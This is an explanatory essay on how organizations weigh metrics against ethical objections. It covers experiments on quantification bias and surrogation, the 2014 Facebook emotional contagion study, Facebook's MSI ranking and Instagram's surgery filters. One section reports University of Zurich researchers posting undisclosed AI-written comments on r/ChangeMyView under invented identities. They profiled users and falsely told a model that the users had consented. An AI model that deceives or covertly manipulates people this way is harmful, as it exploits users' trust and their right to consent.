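Some rival explanations had less support. Participants rated a restaurant's cost as about equally important whether they expected to see it in dollars or in symbols, which suggests that they did not take a number as a hint that a criterion was important. It also seems unlikely that they misread the graphs, since 78 percent of those asked could tell that the gap between two bars matched the gap between two numbers. The effect remained when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing.

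Ease of comparison explains only part of the effect. When Chang and colleagues adjusted for how easy participants said the information was to use, the effect fell by about 14 percent in one experiment and 18 percent in another. People may also trust numbers more, a possibility the researchers leave to future studies.

The participants had the same information in either form, so it was a mistake for their choices to change with the form. In a real company, trusting a number more can be reasonable. At the bank, the 4 percent rise in deposits comes from a randomized test, while the worry about overdrafts comes from phone calls, so a manager who gives the deposits more weight may be responding to the quality of the evidence. The experiments suggest that the manager will probably give the deposits somewhat more weight than the evidence justifies, but they don't show how much more.

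They also did not involve anyone objecting on ethical grounds. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear or reverse in moral choices, where people may find relying on numbers distasteful. The results therefore apply more readily to the bank employee's objection, which is about a cost to customers, than to the hospital nurse's.

The experiments suggest a simple precaution. Because choices were fairly stable when both criteria had the same form, a committee that can't put a number on an objection could put the metric into words. The bank's launch memo might say that deposits rose slightly and that some customers will probably overdraw their accounts, with the figures in an appendix. The committee would lose some detail on its first reading, but it would be comparing two verbal descriptions.

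### One option or several

In the 1990s, the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that numbers have little influence on people who can't tell a good value from a bad one. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken an exam the students had never heard of. When students had no information about the range of scores, they gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average rating of 5.1 and one with 1,400 points an average of 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

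Hsee uses the term evaluability for how easily people can judge a value on a criterion without comparing it with another value. Criteria that are hard to evaluate gain influence when people see several options together, which can reverse their preferences.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students in Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 on average and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. They knew what a good grade average was, but without a comparison they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot. The $2,000 difference between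 the joint offers could have been due to chance, but the reversal as a whole was much too large to be explained that way.

The bank's rise in deposits is easy to evaluate because everyone knows that zero means no change. A report of 300 extra overdrafts means little to someone who doesn't know whether the bank usually has 500 a month or 50,000. An objector who has a number should therefore also give the usual figure.

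Objections of principle may have an advantage when options are judged separately, because many rest on a yes-or-no fact that anyone can evaluate. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Lowenthal (1993) in which participants judged two imaginary candidates for Congress. One would bring 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a misdemeanor, and the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants preferred the candidate who would bring more jobs when they compared the two side by side, but they rated the one with the clean record higher when they judged each separately.

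If this carries over to the hospital, the board would give a lot of weight to the patients' lack of consent to the use of their letters when it considered the program on its own. It would give this less weight when comparing the program with a second one, trained only on letters from patients who had agreed, if the second program's drafts were visibly worse. But the comparison would also show the board how much quality it would give up by asking permission, which it needs to know, so neither approach is always fairer.

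Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dishes at a time valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones. A 2025 SIPS conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, describes a replication of that research with 403 people. People who saw one option at a time again valued the lesser one more in all three studies, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original. The evidence that people choose the larger option when they see both was weaker.

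### When the measure replaces the goal

Accounting research offers one reason a manager might dismiss a good objection. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term "surrogation" for managers acting as though a measure were the goal it stands for.

Suppose the bank adopted deposits as a measure of how well it helps customers save, and the employee who takes the calls says that some of the new deposits are rent money. This is a problem with the measure, but a manager who has forgotten that deposits are a proxy and thinks of them as saving may see only a complaint about a successful product. This can happen even if the manager isn't greedy. Choi and colleagues explain it by attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

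Pay still makes surrogation worse. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more of it when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several. The bank could therefore base bonuses on deposits, overdrafts and how long money stays in an account.

The same three researchers then studied whether managers surrogate less when they help set the strategy. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they report that choosing the strategy reduced surrogation but, to their surprise, deliberating about it did not. If this holds more widely, a workshop on what the company's metrics mean may do little to reduce surrogation among people who have no say in the goals.

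Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023), in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, found that managers working on new products also surrogated less when the system for measuring performance was flexible. Organizational culture may matter less. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, found no more surrogation in controlling organizations than in flexible ones, but the experiment had only 80 online participants and could easily have missed a modest difference.

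### Weak penalties and business decisions

Organizations sometimes respond to an ethical concern by attaching a cost to it, which can backfire. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick showed this in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). Participants imagined managing a factory in an industry that released toxic gas, where companies had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean it. Some participants were told that they faced a small chance of inspection and a modest fine for breaking the agreement, while others faced no penalty.

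Participants who faced the weak penalty were less likely to keep the agreement than those who faced none. They were also more likely to describe the choice as a business decision than an ethical one, when compared with the no-penalty group. The fine seems to have changed the question from whether polluting was right to whether it was profitable, and with a fine that small it often was. A stronger penalty led more participants to keep the agreement than the weak one did.

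This complicates the case for putting a price on harm. If the bank charged its growth team $50 for every extra overdraft, the team might stop asking whether the screen was fair to customers and just budget for the charge. If the objection is about harm, that may be acceptable as long as $50 covers the customer's loss. If the loss is actually $300, customers could end up worse off than if the bank had appealed to the team's conscience. Even an accurate price may not address an objection of principle.

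The factory was hypothetical and no one was exposed to the gas, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain. Real fines also bring legal fees and press coverage, so they hurt a company more than the fine alone would.

### Judging decisions by their results

After a launch, people will judge both the manager and the objector by what happened. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, reports five experiments on this tendency with undergraduates. In one case, a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life if it succeeded, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Participants rated the decision to operate more favorably when told that the man had lived than when told that he had died.

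A bad result can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision when an outsider doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey ruled out this explanation by telling participants that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. Participants who were asked whether results should affect their ratings said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

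At the invented software company, most flagged updates were sound, although a flag could still justify a delay. A manager who judged each flag by how the update turned out would gradually learn to ignore flags, which could seriously affect the people who raise them.

Outcome bias can also lead people to give objectors too much credit. Boisjoly's warning about Challenger was reasonable given the evidence he had that night, and would have been just as reasonable if the shuttle had landed safely. A worse argument that happened to come before a disaster might have earned similar praise. To avoid both mistakes, a company could have reviewers grade the reasons for a decision before they learn how it turned out.

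### Objections to experiments

People's objections can be inconsistent too. Michelle Meyer and colleagues gave an example in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), which covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into patients' veins. Some participants read that the director would print a safety checklist on the back of doctors' badges, and others read that the director would hang it on posters. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other, then adopt whichever saved more lives.

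Participants mostly found both the badges and the posters appropriate, but they rated an experiment comparing the two as less appropriate. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, and it was as strong among relevant professionals and people with more education. Some participants thought an experiment requires patients' consent but a new policy does not, and some thought experts should already know what works. Neither belief fully explained the results.

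In *Critical Condition* (2020), Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn concluded that people object to bad policies, not to experiments. The paper followed public anger at experiments by companies such as Facebook. In six studies, participants judged either a change in corporate policy or an experiment that tested it. When people accepted all the policies, they accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or a lack of consent. When they disliked a policy, they disliked an experiment that included it somewhat less than the policy itself.

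The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Meyer and colleagues compared the average rating of the experiment with the average rating of each policy, using separate groups of participants. Mislavsky and his coauthors pointed out that this can make people seem averse to experiments when they aren't. Suppose half of the participants rate badges 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the opposite. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates an experiment by the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2, even though no one objects to experimenting itself.

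Averages can exaggerate people's aversion to experiments, but they don't account for all of it. In *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (2020), Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer had each person rate both policies and the experiment, and some rated the experiment below both policies. The aversion may also depend on the setting, since Meyer's scenarios included hospitals and other public services, while Mislavsky's concerned companies. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize* (2023).

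Acting on an objection of this kind can do harm. The hospital director who cancels the comparison will probably hang the posters everywhere. No patient will have consented to that either, and nobody will find out whether badges would have saved more lives. When someone objects to a test, a review board should ask whether the objector would also oppose making the same change for everyone without testing it. If not, the objector needs a reason why the test is worse. Sometimes there is one, as when researchers withhold a treatment they already know works.

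### From survey participants to committees

Most of Chang's participants were paid about 30 to 60 cents for a survey that took two or three minutes. They decided alone, between options designed to be close. A real committee may spend weeks on a launch that its members have worked on for a year. And if one option is far ahead, the form of the information won't change the decision. A 22-point swing among survey participants therefore doesn't mean that 22 percent of launches would go the other way.

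Discussion within a committee could reduce the bias or increase it. One member may notice that nobody has looked at overdrafts, or explain what a normal number would be. But people who are comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation, and a committee that reviews A/B tests is likely to include many of them. If they all share the bias, discussion may make them more confident but no more accurate.

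The participants in these experiments also had no boss who wanted a particular answer and no customer to lose. Thiokol's managers faced both pressures, and staff who raise ethical concerns at technology companies have said that people with more power demanded numbers from them. A senior manager who asks for data may be biased toward numbers, may really need the evidence or may be politely refusing. An experiment on individuals can show that the bias exists, but it can't show which of these explains a request in a particular meeting.

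A company could learn more by testing its own reviewers. It could give them descriptions of old launches whose results are known, randomly vary whether the objection or the metric appears in words or numbers, and record each person's vote before and after discussion. The reviewers would need to come from teams that don't remember how those launches turned out.

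## The Facebook emotional contagion study

Much of the public anger at corporate experiments dates from June 2014, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a study of 689,003 Facebook users who did not know they were taking part. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people wrote slightly less cheerful posts when Facebook showed them fewer cheerful posts from friends. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University when the experiment ran.

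The researchers wanted to know whether emotions spread online as they do in laboratories. They also wanted to test a claim that friends' happy posts make Facebook users unhappy by comparison, as Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) explain in *Unexpected expectations*. Kramer later wrote that Facebook was also worried that friends' negativity might lead people to avoid the site.

### The experiment and its results

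An algorithm chooses and ranks the friends' posts that appear in Facebook's News Feed. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from its list of positive or negative words. Each post of the targeted type had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given visit. It stayed on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed on another visit.

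About 47 percent of posts contained a positive word and 22 percent a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed more of the feed than hiding a tenth of the negative ones. The group shown fewer positive posts and the group shown fewer negative posts therefore each had their own comparison group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers measured the percentage of their words that were positive and the percentage that were negative.

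| Posts withheld | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.0 fewer | 0.4 more |
| Negative | 0.6 more | 0.7 fewer |

Participants wrote 122 million words during the week, or about 200 each. At that rate, someone shown fewer positive posts would write about 1,000 words in five weeks, with one fewer positive word among them. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. If word use followed a bell curve, a random person shown fewer positive posts would have written less positively than a random member of the comparison group 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

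The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote than on the emotional tone of their posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 percent fewer. This result may have been more useful to Facebook, which depends on people posting.

The word counts are also a doubtful measure of emotion. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, a review of the controversy, notes that LIWC's developers first tried it on diaries and other traditional writing, not on short status updates. A program that counts words can score "not a good day" as positive. Users may also have matched the tone of what they read without feeling any different. Kramer and his coauthors had already argued that LIWC scores track other measures of well-being, and that imitation can't explain why people used more negative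 words after seeing fewer positive ones. But that increase in negative words was the smallest of the four effects, at 0.001 standard deviations, and the study didn't ask users how they felt.

### Who reviewed the study

Facebook ran the experiment under its own rules because the Common Rule, the US regulations that protect people in research, did not bind it as a private company. Kramer later referred to "internal review practices", but the public record doesn't show what that review considered. The paper treated consent as given because everyone who opens a Facebook account accepts the company's Data Use Policy. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) raises some doubt about whether the clauses allowing research were in force when the experiment ran.

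Cornell's IRB decided that the project did not fall under the university's program for protecting research participants, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The academics received only anonymized data, and Social Science Space found no sign that anyone had broken US law. Yet the paper credits all three authors, including two at Cornell, with designing the research.

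PNAS received the paper in October 2013, 21 months after the experiment, so rejecting it would not have protected any of the users. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited it, told The Atlantic that the authors' letter had reported Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a website that covers problems in scientific publishing. She said she was not second-guessing that decision. So Fiske understood that Cornell had approved the work, but Cornell had decided that it had nothing to review.

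After the public outcry, PNAS editor-in-chief Inder Verma published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that PNAS requires authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook had no duty to do so and the rule did not prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. He stood by the decision to publish the paper, though he called it a matter of concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

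Facebook relied on its users' acceptance of a policy, Cornell relied on the fact that Facebook had run the experiment, and PNAS relied on Cornell. Each had a defensible reason to treat the ethics as someone else's responsibility. As a result, nobody outside Facebook seems to have judged beforehand whether it was acceptable to run the experiment on its users.

This case differs from the Challenger launch, where engineers objected and were overruled. Little is on record about whether anyone at Facebook objected before January 2012. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, wrote in *Research at Facebook* that the company was "unprepared for the reaction". Perhaps nobody had objected, or perhaps somebody had and senior managers never heard about it. The case therefore shows how an experiment can go ahead without independent review, but it is poor evidence that Facebook put a metric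 ahead of an objection.

### The objections and the defense

Many critics objected on principle. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued that informed consent requires at least a description of the research and its foreseeable risks, someone to contact, and a chance to withdraw without penalty. Accepting a general policy when opening an account provides little of this, and users could not opt out of an experiment they did not know about. In *Emotional Contagion*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik identifies the lack of consent and of meaningful outside review as the two main complaints.

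Critics also objected to the possible harm. Facebook had hidden cheerful posts partly to see whether people would become less cheerful. The paper mentions no attempt to exclude teenagers or people with depression, and the only selection condition it states is that people used Facebook in English. When Kramer apologized in a Facebook post, some users replied by describing their own depression and hardship.

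The charge that Facebook set out to make people sad is only partly fair. The researchers did not know beforehand whether hiding happy posts would hurt readers or help them, since such posts might make readers unhappy by comparison. But their paper's main hypothesis was that people who saw fewer positive posts would become less positive, so the researchers had to take that possibility seriously.

The best-known defense came from Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who later studied why people object to experiments comparing two acceptable policies. She and five coauthors wrote in *Nature* on behalf of 27 other ethicists. Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook's Controversial Mood Study* quotes their warning of "a chilling effect on valuable research", which they thought would drive such studies underground. They considered the risk small and the change to the feed similar to Facebook's daily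 filtering. At the time, the algorithm picked about 300 of the 1,500 updates available to an average user.

Meyer (2015) calls the habit of objecting to a test but not to an untested change the "A/B illusion". If Facebook had decided that gloomy posts were bad for business and hidden them from everybody, it would have affected far more people and learned nothing about the consequences.

The small average effect partly answers the objection about harm, because it makes it unlikely that the experiment noticeably changed what most people wrote. But severe harm to a few people would barely change the average. Participants used about 50 positive words per 1,000. If one in every 1,000 people who saw fewer positive posts, or about 155 people, had become so unhappy that they stopped using positive words altogether, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.05 words per 1,000, a twentieth of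 the change the researchers found. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published averages can't rule it out.

No one knew the size of the effect when the experiment began, so a reviewer in January 2012 would have had to judge the risk from the plan, which was to alter feeds for one week without adding any posts. The reviewer might reasonably have called the risk low and still asked Facebook to exclude minors.

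Kramer and his coauthors also argued that such a small effect mattered because, across Facebook, even the smallest effect in the study would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, with possible consequences for public health. The risk to each participant could still be low, since the experiment lasted a week and the findings could inform the feed for years. But anyone who multiplies a small benefit by the number of users has to count small harms the same way.

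None of this affects the objection of principle, which is that the users hadn't agreed to the experiment. That would be true even if it had changed nobody's writing. The comparison with ordinary changes to the feed is more relevant, because critics who accept those changes have to explain why the experiment was different. They can reply that people expect Facebook to sort posts by what will interest them, not to test whether it can alter their mood. But many users didn't know that Facebook filtered their feeds at all, which weakens this reply. The comparison is no reply to a critic who objects to all secret filtering.

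The defense also doesn't explain why Facebook told nobody afterward. Advance notice might have changed what people wrote, but the experiment was over by February 2012, and Facebook could have told them then without affecting the results. Mary Gray, who researches technology and society, suggested an email with the results and a link to the posts each person had missed. Facebook could also have let people delete their data. Hancock came to favor notifying people after an experiment. Alex John London, one of Meyer's coauthors, told Carnegie Mellon University that explicit consent was not necessary but would have been better.

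The prediction that such research would go underground is hard to check because hidden experiments leave no public trace. Salganik thinks it may have come true, though there was at least one exception. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid described an experiment in which it told badly matched pairs that they were a 90 percent match, and these pairs exchanged nearly as many messages as well-matched ones. Even if the prediction was right, it only gives critics a reason to be careful about what they demand and doesn't show that the Facebook study was acceptable.

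### Facebook's internal research review

In October 2014, Schroepfer announced that a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would conduct an enhanced review of certain research before it began. The review would cover any work with academics, as well as research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal matters, such as emotions. He added that Facebook should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment.

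That last remark alarmed Meyer. In *Facebook Announces New Research Policies* (2014), she argued that the company should look at how much risk a study adds, not whether it is an experiment. She also thought it was impossible to judge the new panel without knowing who sat on it, whether they had any training in research ethics, and whether a researcher could appeal its decisions. University boards wrongly approve some studies and block others, and she feared that Facebook was copying a system that didn't work well.

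In 2016, Molly Jackman, who managed public policy research at Facebook, described the company's research review process in a law review article with her colleague Lauri Kanerva and in a company post, *Research review at Facebook*. An employee proposed a project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine work, such as a test of a button's color, but sent sensitive projects to a group of five experts, who could consult others inside or outside the company. These projects began only when the full group agreed that the benefits were clear and the possible downsides had been addressed.

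Any one of the group's five members could hold up a study, so in principle their objections had force. The emotional contagion experiment would almost certainly have gone to the group. But all five were Facebook employees, and the company declined to name them, according to the Benton Institute. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* quotes Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University: "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired". The group also saw only the projects that research leads chose to send it.

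The test Jackman describes weighs benefits against costs and risks, and her post doesn't mention consent. Under that test, a member could easily have objected that a study would upset teenagers, but would have had more trouble objecting that Facebook had no right to run it without asking users, because the company held that they had consented to research when they signed up.

Jackman's post gives no count of the proposals the group rejected or changed. It appears to be the last detailed account Facebook gave of the process, so it is unclear how long the group lasted or whether it ever stopped a study the company wanted.

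### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Ten years after Facebook's announcement, researchers linked to the University of Zurich began an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, this time after an ethics committee had raised objections. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted comments written by AI models without disclosing it, although the forum bans such comments. In the preliminary results, the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's views, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

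Some of the comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another AI model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

The project had gone to an ethics committee at the university in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.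 The researchers broke the forum's rules and told participants nothing until the experiment was over, but their draft paper described the study as approved by the committee.

The researchers may also have changed the plan. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the committee had considered arguments based on values, but that the researchers never sought approval for replies tailored to personal details.

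The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who made it public on April 26, 2025, and filed a complaint with the university. The researchers told the moderators that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

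This defense weighs the value of the findings against the risk of trauma, so it addresses only part of the objection about harm and no other objections. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, argued that the study had damaged the forum itself, because its members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Checking each comment for upsetting content would miss that damage. The moderators also objected on principle. They said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but would not accept anyone secretly manipulating their members.

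The findings may also have been less valuable than the university thought. Pursuit points out that the study had no controls for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in another Swiss canton, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious" in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

Later studies cast doubt on the claim that such research wasn't feasible with consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment whose participants learned at the start that they might see persuasive material. People who have agreed to a study may be more guarded than people on a forum,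 so these designs don't test exactly the same thing. But they show that researchers can hide which messages come from an AI without hiding the whole experiment.

The university soon stopped defending the experiment. Within days of the disclosure, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologized, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

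It was as hard to establish who was responsible as it had been in 2014. The university told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she first had to determine whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

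Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons how she would have reviewed the study. She said researchers may sometimes proceed without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge gained justifies it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research within a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, in this case the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI's comments, similarly recommends consulting communities as well as protecting individuals.

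Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim, which she thought would probably have kept the study from being classed as low-risk. The researchers were better placed to stop it because, by their own account, they checked every comment for harm, but they still posted the ones with false identities.

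## Engagement metrics at Facebook and Instagram

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the goal of the News Feed would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Employees soon warned that the new system rewarded outrage. At Instagram, which Facebook owned, others warned that filters imitating plastic surgery could harm teenage girls. Both disputes reached Zuckerberg in April 2020, and he rejected most of what his staff wanted in each.

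The public knows about these decisions because of leaks and lawsuits. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal read internal memos about the News Feed, and several US states sued the company, now called Meta, and quoted its emails in their complaints. Even when the emails are genuine, a complaint contains one side's allegations, and leakers and lawyers choose documents that support their case. If executives had accepted nine out of ten staff warnings, every email quoted in a complaint could still be about the one they rejected. The documents are therefore poor evidence of how often the company put a metric ahead of an objection, though they do show what individual employees wrote.

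### Points for "meaningful social interactions"

Zuckerberg's public reason for the 2018 change was research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. He presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz describe a second reason found in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The two reasons are compatible. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

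Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The News Feed favored posts that seemed likely to produce many points.

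Suppose one user posts a holiday photo and another posts an angry claim about immigration. Leaving out the multipliers, they might score as follows.

| | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 × 1 = 200 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Reactions | 20 × 5 = 100 | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments | 5 × 30 = 150 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Total | 450 | 1,240 |

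The political post scored nearly three times as much as the photo because people argued about it, even though it got 130 interactions and the photo got 225. Under these point values, its score would still be 1,240 if 25 of its 30 comments were insults.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on Facebook had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the drop in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users felt that their feeds had become worse. The surveys were an early sign that MSI was becoming a worse proxy for time well spent.

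### Warnings about outrage

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, but Facebook had the data to check his claim.

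Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and wrote that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on some kinds of public posts, including news and political ones. Researchers also found that false, toxic and violent material was far too common among reshared posts. In April 2019, two of the researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

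This is what Goodhart's law would predict, since people who depended on the News Feed had worked out how to earn points. But it's weak evidence about how much the ranking changed politics, because parties that run nasty campaigns have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm, and the Polish figure was one team's estimate of its own behavior. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. The data scientists had claimed only that the change rewarded people for making those divisions worse.

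They focused on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI. When the algorithm decided whether to show someone a post, it also predicted how many comments and shares the post would attract as it passed from one resharer to the next. A post could rise in one person's feed because strangers several steps away were likely to argue about it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

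Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other kinds of content. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues, she wrote that he was open to testing it but did not think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That sentence is Stepanov's account of a meeting, and it leaves open how large a "material" loss would be. The team had test results from civic and health content to support its intuition, but under the memo's rule, even a large drop in false content would not have justified a launch if MSI fell by a material amount. In effect, the company treated engagement as a limit, the way other organizations treat ethical concerns.

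Rejecting the data scientists' fix because it would lower MSI assumed that MSI was a sound metric, which they disputed. They had found that for political content, MSI partly measured anger. Zuckerberg could still have defended the rule on the grounds that extending the fix would also affect harmless posts, such as appeals for a lost dog. He could also have argued that a fall in MSI was a loss for users as well as for the company, but that argument depends on MSI really measuring friends talking to each other.

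Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any algorithm, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. In August 2021, the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics had turned out to outweigh the benefits. So the company accepted much of the objection about sixteen months after the memo, following user surveys and public criticism over the attack on the US Capitol. This supports the staff's judgment about political content, but it doesn't show how much harm an earlier change would have prevented.

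### Instagram's plastic surgery filters

Instagram's filters alter faces in photos and videos. Some add makeup or elf ears, and others imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. According to a 2018 presentation quoted in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, the business purpose of such camera effects was to increase camera use and give teenagers a reason to open the camera every day.

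Some staff were already uneasy about beauty filters. One employee predicted that the filters would "undoubtedly perform well" if tested, but added that people can want something in the short term that isn't healthy for them. If so, a good A/B test result would be almost no evidence that the filters were safe.

In October 2018, the company commissioned a Duke University psychologist who specialized in eating disorders and body image to review the research. The psychologist concluded that the risks of editing selfies and viewing manipulated photos "far outweigh the benefits". The risks included eating disorders and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Tennessee alleges that the company released surgery-style filters anyway and temporarily banned them only after critical press coverage in October 2019.

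That November, Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, proposed making the ban permanent. Her proposal covered filters that beautified a face in ways only surgery could achieve. It did not cover effects that makeup could achieve, or filters that turned people into animals or characters.

Most of the executives who commented agreed with her. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, wrote that the company had consulted nearly 20 outside experts and academics and that they were "nearly unanimous on the harm". A later briefing document gave the number as 21, and lawyers at a 2026 trial referred to a panel of 18. Vishal Shah, a vice president of product at Instagram, supported the ban even though he expected it to reduce use of the app's camera.

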